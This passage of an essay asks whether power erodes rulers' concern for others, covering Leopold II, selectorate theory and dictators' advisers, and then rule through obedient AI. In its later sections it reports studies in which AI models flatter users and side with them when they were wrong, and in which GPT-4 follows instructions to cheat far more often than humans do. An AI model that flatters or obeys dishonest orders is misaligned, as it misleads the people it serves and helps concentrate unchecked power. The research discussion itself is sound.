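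Selten argues that most of these leaders must have functioned well before they gained power, because it is hard to win elections while showing contempt for others. This is a weak argument that power changed them, since ambitious people can hide their contempt until they have won, and some voters like candidates who show it.

Researchers have looked for firmer evidence in leaders' speech. Some have found that leaders with signs of hubris syndrome say "we" more often relative to "I", and Magyari, Pléh and Forgács (2022), in *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, looked for such markers in the spontaneous speech of Hungarian prime ministers. Because recorded speech can be dated, researchers can compare a leader's first year with their tenth. But the royal "we" is already one of the criteria for the syndrome, so finding more of it in leaders already labelled hubristic is partly circular.

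Even a perfectly reliable diagnosis would be a poor measure of concern for others, because by Selten's count 12 of the 14 criteria refer to grandiosity. A prime minister could be certain that history was on her side and still be upset by a visit to a flooded town. The psychiatrist Gerald Russell, quoted on Lord David Owen's website, welcomed the idea in 2011 but thought it might need refining before psychiatrists adopted it. His view still seems about right. The best next step would be Selten's proposal to recruit successful young politicians and follow them for years, starting before anyone knows which will reach the top.

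According to The Psychologist, Owen and Davidson put most hope in term limits and in holding leaders accountable. Those remedies would make just as much sense if power only revealed leaders' character or tempted them.

### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 until his death in 1909, under a constitution that he openly regretted. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, where he had no parliament to deal with. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls this case of one man ruling two countries under very different limits a nearly perfect natural experiment.

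In Belgium, Leopold presided over reforms that were progressive for their day. Workers gained the right to strike in 1873. In 1886 he backed a large programme of road and railway building to relieve unemployment, and in 1889 he supported a law that banned employing children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours a day.

King Leopold II of Belgium never visited the Congo, where his agents forced people to collect quotas of rubber. His private army, the Force Publique, earned low wages and depended on commissions for what it delivered. Its soldiers beat, mutilated and killed people who fell short. As many as ten million people may have died, but the number is uncertain because nobody had counted the population beforehand.

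In 1889 Leopold II ruled both Belgium and the Congo Free State. Because the same man ruled both, selection can't explain why he treated the two populations so differently. A general loss of empathy can't explain it either, since that would also have affected how he treated Belgians. The comparison shows that a ruler's good record in one place can be a very poor guide to what the same person would do elsewhere.

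Leopold II's treatment of the Congolese does not show that power changed him. It would do so only if he had treated them well at first and worse later. Even if he did become harsher, the growing demand for rubber would be an obvious explanation. Barbara Emerson, a biographer generally hostile to him, found that his attitude to social questions in Belgium changed little throughout his life. He favoured relieving misery, in a paternalistic way, and there is no clear sign that owning the Congo eroded his concern for Belgian workers.

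Perhaps neither Belgium nor the Congo shows Leopold's real character, although Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the Congo does, because Leopold could choose how to govern there. Someone can care about one group of people and be indifferent to another, and a European king of the 1880s could easily have felt some concern for Belgian miners and none for Africans. Leopold's incentives also differed, since he personally received the Congo's profits but not Belgium's.

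To set racism aside as an explanation, Bueno de Mesquita compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in the same territory in 1965 and ruled it for 32 years. Mobutu was the same race as his subjects and, like Leopold, depended on a small group of supporters. He stole on a huge scale and was responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths. The comparison is good evidence that a ruler can plunder the Congo without being racist, but much weaker evidence that racism made no difference to Leopold, whose victims probably numbered in the millions.

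Accountability to voters does not explain Leopold's conduct in Belgium very well either. When he came to the throne, only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians, about 2%, could vote. An eleven-year-old girl working in a coal mine in 1889 could not vote, and her father probably could not. Leopold may have feared unrest more than elections, as strikes and riots had spread through the industrial towns in 1886, or he may have cared a little about the workers.

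### Treating people well because you need them

Bueno de Mesquita uses selectorate theory to explain the contrast without assuming any change in a ruler's motives. The theory assumes that all rulers want to stay in office and to control as much money as possible. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and some chance of sharing in the privileges of power. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. It may include millions of voters in a democracy and a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

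Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash or permission to take bribes, or with public goods that everyone enjoys, such as roads and safety. Private goods cost more as the number of supporters grows. A ruler with $50 million to hand out can give 1,000 officers $50,000 each, but a million voters would get only $50 each and would probably prefer that the money be spent on a hospital.

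A later version of the theory has a simple budget. The leader provides g units of public goods at a price of p each, and gives z units of private goods to each of the W people in the coalition, at a total cost of pg + Wz. Suppose a supporter's satisfaction is √g + √z, one of the forms used in that version. The cheapest way to keep supporters satisfied is to make the last dollar spent on each kind of good add the same amount of satisfaction, so that

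1/(2p√g) = 1/(2W√z).

This gives √g/√z = W/p. Spending on public goods, pg, is then W/p times spending on private goods, Wz. The table assumes that one unit of public goods costs as much as giving one unit of private goods to each of 10,000 people.

| People in the winning coalition | Share of this spending that goes to public goods |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

The ruler is equally selfish in every row. Fear of revolution gives rulers a second reason to provide public goods, because people outside the coalition may rebel if they get nothing.

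The theory still leaves room for a ruler's own concern for people, which matters most when the ruler needs the fewest supporters. A ruler with a small coalition can buy its loyalty cheaply and has a lot of money left. Bueno de Mesquita accepts that a public-spirited ruler could spend this money on good works, and gives Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as examples. But he thinks that such rulers are rare and that most of them have bad ideas about how to help.

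Some evidence suggests that individual rulers matter more when they are less constrained. In 2005 Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died unexpectedly, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with how the country was doing. According to *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), Jones and Olken found that unconstrained autocrats do the most harm as individual leaders. This is evidence that institutions don't explain everything, but it doesn't show that power changes rulers, since a ruler can make a large difference without having changed in office.

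Leopold does not fit neatly into selectorate theory. It predicts that rulers will want as small a coalition as they can get, yet he helped to promote votes for all Belgian men. Bueno de Mesquita sees this as realism about his position as a constitutional monarch. That may be right, but the theory could then have explained his opposing the vote just as well.

### Years in office and personal rule

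Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita found in *Political Life Cycles* that the longer leaders had been in power, the fewer freedoms and public goods they provided, and the larger the share of rewards that went to their core supporters. This decline may suggest that power corrupted the leaders, but does not establish it. The pattern held for democratic leaders as well as autocrats, although the effects were small compared with the differences between political systems.

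In their explanation, which does not involve character, new leaders take support from anyone who offers it, then gradually find out which supporters they like and trust, and replace the rest. Suppose a leader likes half of the original supporters and has a 20% chance each year of spotting each of the others. A supporter on the first day has a 50% chance of being someone the leader likes. That chance rises to about 75% for a supporter who is still there after five years, and to about 90% after ten. Supporters who expect to keep their privileges for life will accept smaller rewards now and will fight harder to protect the leader, including against the public. The leader can then give everyone less.

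So a ruler would probably govern worse over time even if their character never changed. The decline is equally consistent with power changing the ruler's character, and the finding alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Political scientists have also studied personalization, in which one person takes over decisions that a party or an army used to make. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz built a measure of it from signs such as whether the leader personally controls the security services and appointments to high office. In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues used new data on how far leaders had personalized power and concluded that personalization increases repression.

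Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) are more cautious, writing in *The Personalist Penalty* that personalist dictatorships are not necessarily more repressive than those with strong institutions. The two views may not conflict, because a regime can become more repressive as one man takes it over and still be milder than a brutal one-party state. Their paper is about economic growth, which from 1961 to 2010 averaged 1.37% a year in personalist autocracies, 2.31% in other autocracies and 2.4% in democracies. Poor public services may partly explain the gap, but war and low investment may too, so slow growth is a very indirect sign that a ruler doesn't care about the public.

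Repression is a better measure, but rulers also choose its form for practical reasons. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor (2014) argue in *A Dictator's Toolkit* that dictators who bring rivals into parties and legislatures have less need for broad restrictions that anger the whole population. Such dictators have more reason to use violence against individuals, because a rival can build a following inside the system. A dictator may therefore relax censorship and start torturing colleagues without having become kinder or crueller.

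The most useful comparison is between periods when the same dictator faced stronger and weaker constraints. Nyrup (2020), in *The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat?*, made this comparison using new data on members of governments around the world, and distinguished constraints from a strong ruling elite from those of an organized civil society. Economic results under the same dictator were better when others constrained him. But only constraints from civil society were associated with improvements in human development, measured by infant mortality and primary school enrolment. Perhaps ministers who can stand up to a dictator mostly use their strength to benefit people like themselves.

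Comparing each ruler's behavior at different times rules out selection for a fixed trait as the explanation for any change, but it doesn't rule out a change in character. When a dictator purges his last independent minister, he loses a restraint and gains power at once, and either could explain what he does next.

Researchers could learn more from rulers whose constraints were restored, just as they could from officials who move to a better-run place, although a dictator who stayed harsh might only be trying to survive. Nyrup's study of Kyrgyzstan comes fairly close to such a case. After the Tulip Revolution of 2005, the government spent more on health care and education, even though the country did not become a democracy. But the revolution also replaced the president, so the study does not compare the same ruler before and after.

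None of these studies measured what rulers felt, and none separates altered character from weaker constraints.

### What rulers do not hear

Some of the harm rulers do comes from not knowing what is happening. People who fear punishment keep bad news to themselves, so a ruler who frightens everyone loses the information he needs to survive. Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma.

The Force Publique shows how rewards can also distort information. Officers wanted proof of how many rebels their soldiers had killed, so soldiers brought back severed right hands and collected payment for them. They soon began mutilating people indiscriminately to raise the count. Each hand was recorded as a dead rebel, but an American witness saw the hands of small children among them.

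Egorov and Sonin argue that dictators may deliberately choose advisers who know less. In their model, a dictator is sometimes vulnerable and can then survive by choosing a safe policy that has drawbacks. An adviser receives a warning that may be wrong, and can either pass it on or hide it and hope to do well under the next ruler.

Suppose the dictator is vulnerable one year in five. A very good adviser reads the signs correctly 95% of the time, and a poor one 60% of the time. When the good adviser sees signs of danger, the chance that the dictator really is vulnerable is

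(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83.

Hiding the warning is then quite likely to bring the dictator down, so betrayal may be worth it. For the poor adviser, the same calculation gives only 0.27, so betrayal isn't worth the risk and he stays loyal. But he misses 40% of real dangers, compared with 5% for the good adviser.

A dictator who has jailed and killed opponents can expect the same treatment if he falls, so he comes to value an adviser's loyalty more than good advice. He then makes worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin think this helps explain Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By then Putin had given high posts to as many as seven former bodyguards, and he ignored experts who did not fully support the war.

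On this account, a ruler can cause a catastrophe without caring any less about people than he did at the start. Applying this to every catastrophe would be too generous, because rulers have some control over what they hear. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialize China quickly, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, the state took grain that villagers needed to eat, and tens of millions starved. Mao may not have known the full scale of the famine at first. But in 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter criticizing the campaign. Mao dismissed Peng, and the famine went on for about two more years.

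How a ruler responds to bad news is much better evidence of his concern for his subjects than the harm they suffer. A ruler who sends food when he hears of a famine probably didn't know about it before. One who punishes the messenger has at least decided he would rather not know, and has taught everyone else to keep quiet.

### Rulers who became milder

Some rulers improve over time. Francisco Franco won the Spanish Civil War in 1939 and had tens of thousands of opponents executed during and after it. Repression later fell drastically, and in the late 1950s he appointed competent economists whose reforms laid the foundations for rapid growth. Egorov and Sonin mention him as an exception to the usual decline, though they think he fits their model because repression fell before he appointed the economists.

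Franco may have mellowed, but he also had less use for executions because he had already killed, jailed or driven abroad most of the people who could threaten him. He approved five more executions in September 1975, two months before he died.

Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the fourth king of Bhutan, handed daily government to a cabinet in 1998, had a democratic constitution drafted, and abdicated in 2006, although many of his subjects would have preferred him to stay. This is hard to explain as a way of keeping power. Yet around 1990 his government had driven out or frightened away roughly 100,000 Nepali-speaking people, and he seems to have been much less concerned about them.

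These two cases show that absolute power doesn't always make rulers worse, but they can't show how often it does. Suppose 200 autocrats changed at random, half for the worse and half for the better. A historian could fill a long book with examples from either half, depending on whether they believed Acton or admired strong leaders. If people pick rulers like Franco for the brutality of their first years, those rulers are also bound to look milder later, because they had little room to get worse.

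A fairer test would start with every autocrat who took power in some period, including those who lasted only six months. Researchers would collect letters, diaries and recordings of private conversations from before and after each ruler took power, remove the dates, and ask people who did not know the outcome to rate how much concern for others each passage showed. Most rulers probably left too few papers from before they took power.

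## Whether rule through obedient AI would erode a ruler's concern for others

Past rulers all needed people to carry out their orders. Leopold needed the Force Publique, and Mao needed officials to collect the grain. Under AI-enabled rule, machines would do the work, police the streets and advise the ruler. If AI speeds up medical progress enough, the ruler might also hold power far longer than anyone has so far.

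Ruthless people may be more likely to end up in such a position, but that is a separate problem. Suppose the position goes to Marta Lind while she is still a fair and patient inspector. She wishes most people well, holds a few grudges and likes her own comfort about as much as anyone does. Would she care less about her subjects after thirty years, or after two hundred?

Nobody has studied a person who rules through obedient AI. Two writers, Seth Herd and the pseudonymous cousin_it, argued online in 2026 about whether such rule would erode the ruler's concern for others. They exchanged drafts for about a month, each revising in response to the other, and still disagreed at the end. Both would prefer that nobody build powerful AI that obeys one person.

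### Does secure power make people better?

Herd assumes that most people wish others more good than harm. He also thinks that people behave very differently in different circumstances, that circumstances gradually change their character, and that competition and fear make them worse. Past rulers faced a lot of both, since losing power could mean torture or death for them and their families. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would be free of both, so Herd concludes that secure power "probably purifies".

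He also argues that most of the suffering past rulers caused came from greed or ignorance, not malice. Russian nobles, he says, exploited their serfs for money and were rarely sadistic, though he admits that he learned about serfdom by asking AI models. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years. If AI made everyone's needs cheap to meet and gave the ruler accurate forecasts, neither greed nor ignorance would give the ruler much reason to hurt anyone.

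Finally, the ruler would have decades or centuries to reflect, with help from an honest and extremely capable AI adviser. Herd expects that when critics call the ruler a tyrant and a buffoon, the ruler will ask the adviser whether the critics have a point, and will improve as a result.

He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, and of a very bad one at 1% to 10%. He acknowledges that these are guesses. They depend mainly on how likely the ruler is to be a horrible person from the start, so they barely account for the possibility that a decent ruler gets worse.

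In reply, cousin_it argues that people have usually fared worse when power over them was more absolute and less accountable, and gives Leopold II as an example. People may not be safer if the ruler has no use for their labour. The early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, who suffered terribly. A ruler with resources to spare might prefer to spend them on other creatures, perhaps ones designed to be more pleasing than humans. Even a ruler who wanted to do good could force a religion or an ideology on everyone.

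The two writers disagree most sharply about the AI adviser. According to cousin_it, rulers have always wanted yes-men and will want a yes-man AI, so they won't accept an honest one. With nobody to contradict them, their sense of morality may drift towards self-aggrandizement until other people seem less important or less real.

Tom Davidson hopes that a ruler would behave better once secure, and his reasoning is much like Herd's. But Forethought also lists sadism and revenge among the dangers of human takeover, and abundance doesn't remove either of them.

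These writers are partly considering different mechanisms. AI-enabled rule would change at least seven things that could affect a ruler's concern for others, some by strengthening it and others by weakening it.

| Mechanism | What AI-enabled rule would change | Likely effect on the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The ruler needs nobody's work or loyalty | Less attention to people, though perhaps a stronger sense of duty |
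| Threat | Coups and revolts are no longer a danger | Less cruelty out of fear, but also less restraint |
| Distance | Machines carry out orders, and the ruler need never meet the people affected | Less concern, unless the ruler chooses to look |
| Flattery | The ruler can have an adviser that always agrees | Less concern; an honest adviser might have the opposite effect |
| Accountability | Nobody can reward or punish the ruler | Worse conduct, even if concern stays the same |
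| Competition | A single ruler has no rivals; several rulers may compete harder than ever | More generosity with one ruler, less with several |
| Time | Rule may last for decades or centuries | Any steady change, good or bad, adds up |

### Fear and greed

In approach-inhibition theory, threats restrain powerful people, which is nearly the opposite of Herd's claim about fear. Both could be partly right, since fear makes a manager keep quiet but can also make a dictator shoot his generals. A secure ruler has no reason for either the restraint or the violence.

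The Swiss experiment in which leaders divided money is the closest thing to a test, because the leaders had no rivals and nobody could punish them. Those whose power stayed the same behaved about as well at the end as at the start, so security didn't make them better or worse in that short time. Those who gained power behaved worse, and fear of rivals or punishment can't explain the change.

Greed can explain why leaders took the money, though, and Herd expects greed to stop being a problem once there is abundance. The leaders gained five points for every six that their followers lost. If a leader cares about a follower's points 80% as much as her own, and considers only the totals, she counts the follower's loss of 6 points as 4.8. That is less than the 5 she gains, so she takes the money. Most people would call that a lot of concern for a stranger. The experiment is therefore compatible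 with Herd's premise that most people have goodwill, and some of the leaders who took money might be generous rulers if generosity cost them almost nothing.

Abundance may not satisfy everyone, however. Richer people help slightly more than poorer people, but helping is also a smaller sacrifice for them, and none of them is so rich that there is nothing left to want. A ruler who wants a comfortable life will eventually have everything he needs for it, but one who wants as many monuments to himself as possible will always have a use for more resources.

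Herd also doubts that people can hold grudges for centuries. That may be true, but a ruler with obedient AI could take revenge on every enemy within a week of taking power, before any grudges had faded.

If several people each controlled powerful AI, they would still have rivals to fear. In that case, cousin_it expects the winners to be those who do the least for ordinary people, because helping them leaves fewer resources for competing. Herd agrees that competition would make things worse, which is one reason he prefers a single ruler or a small group that cooperates.

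### Treating people well when they are powerless

Fiske's theory and the social distance theory both predict that a ruler who needs nobody will pay little attention to other people. But treatment may not get steadily worse as the gap in power widens. *Less power or powerless* (2008) describes experiments with a modified ultimatum game. In the ordinary version, one person proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. As the researchers shifted power towards the person making the offer, offers fell, as cousin_it would predict. But when the recipients had no power at all, offers rose.

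The apparent reason is that people felt a social responsibility towards someone who was completely helpless, but still saw someone with a little power as an opponent. This is probably the best experimental evidence for a hopeful view of absolute power, and it supports the theory that power can feel like a duty.

This setting is still very different from ruling a country. The people making offers had one recipient to think about, and they didn't have to keep feeling responsible for years. A ruler would have millions of subjects and might get used to their helplessness. The recipients did not expect to do better without any power, and preferred to have some.

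In *Interplay between different forms of power and meritocratic considerations shapes fairness perceptions*, Lois and Riedl found that bargainers who had something good to fall back on if they failed to agree kept more for themselves and had more self-serving views of what was fair. Having more say over the decision had similar effects.

Obedient AI would give a ruler an extremely good outside option, since machines could supply nearly everything that people now supply. The change in views about fairness is especially worrying because a ruler who thinks the division is fair has no reason to feel the guilt that might otherwise eventually stop them from taking too much.

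### Giving orders to machines

There is little evidence that people find it easier to order cruelty from a machine than from a person, though it seems plausible. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants decided whether to have a mildly painful electric shock given to another person's hand for a small payment per shock. Sometimes a human pressed the button, and sometimes a simple robot did. The participants watched the hand twitch on a video feed.

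Participants ordered an average of 24.3 shocks through the human and 24.1 through the robot, out of 60 opportunities with each. They felt about equally responsible, at 81% and 82%. Brain scans showed no clear difference in their response to the victim's pain, but only 23 people had usable scans, enough to detect only a large effect. In a second experiment, one brain response was stronger when the robot carried out the order.

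The act of giving orders may affect a ruler's concern for others more than who carries them out. The researchers compared the scans with those from an earlier study in which people pressed the button themselves, and found that commanders had less activity in some brain regions linked to empathy. Different people took part in the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Only giving orders* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) also found that commanders had a reduced sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action. But kings and generals have always given orders, so AI would add little to this effect, except that it would let a ruler avoid ever seeing the results.

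AI may make more difference by letting people give vaguer instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid Americans one cent for every point reported across ten die rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. Two runs of the experiment, with 597 and then 801 people, gave very similar results.

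| How people reported | Share who were honest | Share expected from random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% | Almost none |
| Through a program, with a rule for each number on the die | About 75% | Almost none |
| Through a program, after choosing one of three sets of training examples | About 50% | 33% |
| Through a program, after setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% | 14% |

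Köbis and his co-authors think that people cheat more when they don't have to say explicitly that they want to cheat. That is reasonable, but the last column is a reason for caution. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it carelessly would nearly always count as cheats. But carelessness can't explain all the cheating. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those using the dial cheated as much as they could, whereas random choices would put only one person in seven at that setting.

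A ruler could use AI in much the same way. The ruler could set a goal, such as keeping the capital quiet, and let the AI choose whether to pursue it by holding more concerts or arresting more people. The ruler would never have to decide to arrest anyone, and so may never think about the people in jail.

When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more on the die rolls than they asked humans to. In a similar experiment about paying tax that went to the Red Cross, people wanted a machine to declare slightly less of their income on average (82.9%) than a human (85.0%).

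The machines were much more obedient than the humans, though. When the instructions asked for full cheating on the die rolls, 42% of humans complied, while GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In the tax experiment, the figures were 26% and 61%. The humans who refused did so even though they would have earned a bonus for complying. Newer models may refuse more often, but a ruler whose AI is designed to obey would not face such refusals.

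Refusals can affect a ruler's concern for others as well as the ruler's conduct. When an officer refuses to fire on a crowd, the ruler learns that a decent person thinks the order is wrong. If nobody ever refuses, the ruler has to recognize without help that an order is wrong. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a finding by Cohn and colleagues that people cheat about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. Perhaps people feel less ashamed in front of a machine, in which case a ruler surrounded by machines might feel less shame too.

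That paper's own experiment found that delegation made people behave better. But it used a collective-risk game, in which everyone may lose money if the group does not contribute enough. The players therefore had a selfish reason to want the group to succeed, which a ruler who needs nobody does not have.

### An adviser that always agrees

Flattery by AI has the most direct evidence of all the mechanisms. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than humans. They also sided with the user in 51% of a set of disputes in which readers of an online forum had agreed the user was wrong.

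The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either approved or disapproved. Those who got approval felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or try to put things right, by 28%, 21% and 10%. In letters to the other person, half of those who got approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who got disapproval.

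The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their view of the dispute. An adviser could therefore reduce a ruler's concern for people just by never mentioning them.

Like many experiments on power, these had no neutral group, so they can't show whether flattery made people worse or criticism made them better. That matters less here, because Herd and cousin_it disagree about whether a ruler's adviser would be honest or flattering, and the experiments compare something close to those two cases. The results suggest that Herd is right about the value of an honest adviser and cousin_it about the danger of a yes-man. However, the experiments involved a single conversation and measured what people said they would do afterwards.

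Herd concedes that today's AI flatters people but expects that much more capable AI will no longer do so by accident, because it will have to be good at telling truth from falsehood. A ruler who wanted a flattering adviser would then have to ask for one, and would remember having asked. But an AI that can distinguish truth from falsehood can still withhold the truth if its makers have trained it to please.

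People may also choose flattery without meaning to, because they don't seem to notice it well. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that users rated flattering and critical AIs as equally objective. They also rated the flattering replies higher in quality and were more likely to want to use the flattering AI again. A ruler who tries two AI advisers for a month and keeps the one that seems wiser may well end up with the flatterer while sincerely believing that it is the honest one.

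Herd acknowledges that leaders tend to gather flatterers and that some would tell their AI to flatter them. If so, his case for improvement depends on the ruler wanting criticism, and a long time in power might change what the ruler wants. Tobore's account of how subordinates' praise makes criticism harder to bear would apply equally to praise from an AI.

### Comfort and very long lives

One commenter on the debate raised a different objection, that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve because something has gone wrong in their lives, and a ruler who can have anything may never feel the need to. The commenter compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and faces no difficulty unless they request one, and who would be unlikely to grow into a good adult.

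No experiment on power directly tests whether ruling through obedient AI would erode concern for others. The study by Sabey, Rodell and Matta linked swings in people's sense of power to more perspective-taking. This offers a little support for the idea, since an absolute ruler would probably feel fewer such swings. But many people read, argue and reflect in their free time, and an absolute ruler would have as much free time as they wanted.

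Herd could reply that the ruler only has to become curious about self-improvement once. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that the ruler asks the AI for help in becoming a better person, and that the change lasts. The chance of this happening is about two in three within 30 years and about 97% within a century.

But as the commenter pointed out, the ruler might first ask for a change that ends any interest in improving, such as having the AI remove all feelings of guilt. Suppose there is also a 3 in 10,000 chance of this each day. Whichever request comes first then determines the outcome, and the good one comes first only a quarter of the time. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a very long life would not by itself make a good outcome likely.

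### How far a small concern could shrink

Even a slow decline in concern could become large over a century. For a simple illustration, suppose that a ruler gives a weight w to everyone else's welfare and 1 − w to their own wishes, and that their satisfaction is

U = (1 − w)·ln(spending on self) + w·ln(spending on others).

The logarithms mean that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The ruler is then most satisfied when they spend the share w on other people. If w starts at 5% and shrinks by 2% a year, it is 0.05 × 0.98^t after t years.

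The table assumes eight billion people with no other income. It compares a world that produces $100 trillion a year, roughly today's output, with one that produces a hundred times as much.

| Years in power | Weight on others | Yearly spending per person, today's output | Yearly spending per person, 100 times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $625 | $62,500 |
| 50 | 1.8% | $228 | $22,800 |
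| 100 | 0.7% | $83 | $8,300 |
| 200 | 0.09% | $11 | $1,100 |

If keeping someone alive costs $1,000 a year, the ruler of the richer world still feeds everyone after two centuries, even though the ruler's concern for them has fallen to less than a fiftieth of its original level. At today's output, the same ruler would let people starve from the first year. This is the strongest part of Herd's case, because abundance can make up for a large loss of concern.

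Abundance cannot make up for a concern that disappears. If the weight instead falls by a tenth of a percentage point each year, it initially declines as fast as before, but it reaches zero after 50 years and −5% after a century. At zero, the ruler spends nothing on people, however rich the world is, and may want the land they live on. Below zero, the ruler would pay to make them suffer, and abundance would make that cheaper too.

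So whether concern can reach zero matters more than how quickly it shrinks. The experiments provide almost no evidence about this. Some powerful participants took money or felt little compassion, but nobody has shown that holding power makes ordinary people want strangers to suffer. Hatred of particular groups is more common. A ruler could give substantial weight to most people's welfare and none to a minority's, as Leopold may have done with Belgians and Congolese.

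The illustration also depends on the ruler tiring of luxuries such as statues. If each new statue appealed as much as the last, the ruler would give other people much less, and a richer world would do little to help them. People also need more than food, and a ruler who feeds everyone could still forbid them to leave, disagree or have children.

### Precautions at the start

A ruler who cares about people but worries about caring less later has a reason to take precautions early, as someone might give a friend their car keys before drinking. Herd thinks that people who already hold secure power are unlikely to bind themselves, because it means giving up freedom. But they might do so if they took seriously the possibility that their concern for others would fade.

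Rulers could order the AI to guarantee everyone food, shelter and the freedom to leave, and to refuse any later order that conflicts with this. Such commitments should probably be specific. When Köbis and colleagues tried to stop AI models from cheating, a general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on most of them. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. A later, less caring ruler could also decide what a commitment to "treat people well" meant.

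The ruler could also have engineers build an adviser that will not flatter even if told to. Stanford University reports that researchers modified models to make them less flattering, and that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. Such an adviser should bring up the people affected by a decision without being asked.

As another precaution, the ruler could write down in the first year how a hundred difficult cases should be decided, and the adviser could compare these answers with the ruler's decisions each year. This might reveal a decline too slow for the ruler to notice. It would not prevent one, since many of the Swiss leaders broke a rule they had endorsed before the experiment began.

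One objection is that the ruler could undo these safeguards. If the AI always obeys the latest order, the ruler can abandon a promise or replace an adviser that cannot flatter at any time. If the AI refuses to let the ruler change the rules, the safeguards hold, but the AI is no longer fully obedient. The ruler's early mistakes would then be as hard to reverse as their good intentions. For example, a devout ruler might make a religious law permanent and regret it twenty years later.

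A compromise would be to allow changes to the guarantees but delay them. If every change took five years to come into force, a ruler could not abolish the guarantees in a fit of anger. But a delay offers little protection against gradual drift. In the illustration, concern shrinks by only about 10% in five years, and a ruler who no longer wants to feed people will probably still not want to five years later.

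Requiring other people's consent would protect better against drift, as long as the ruler could not choose or threaten those people. It might work because the ruler's power would no longer be unchecked. Herd thinks a small group in control would be safer than one person, partly because a single member with terrible values would have less influence. The best time to insist on a consent requirement is before the ruler's power is secure, while the ruler still needs engineers to build the system and soldiers to protect it, and they can refuse to help unless the ruler accepts the requirement.
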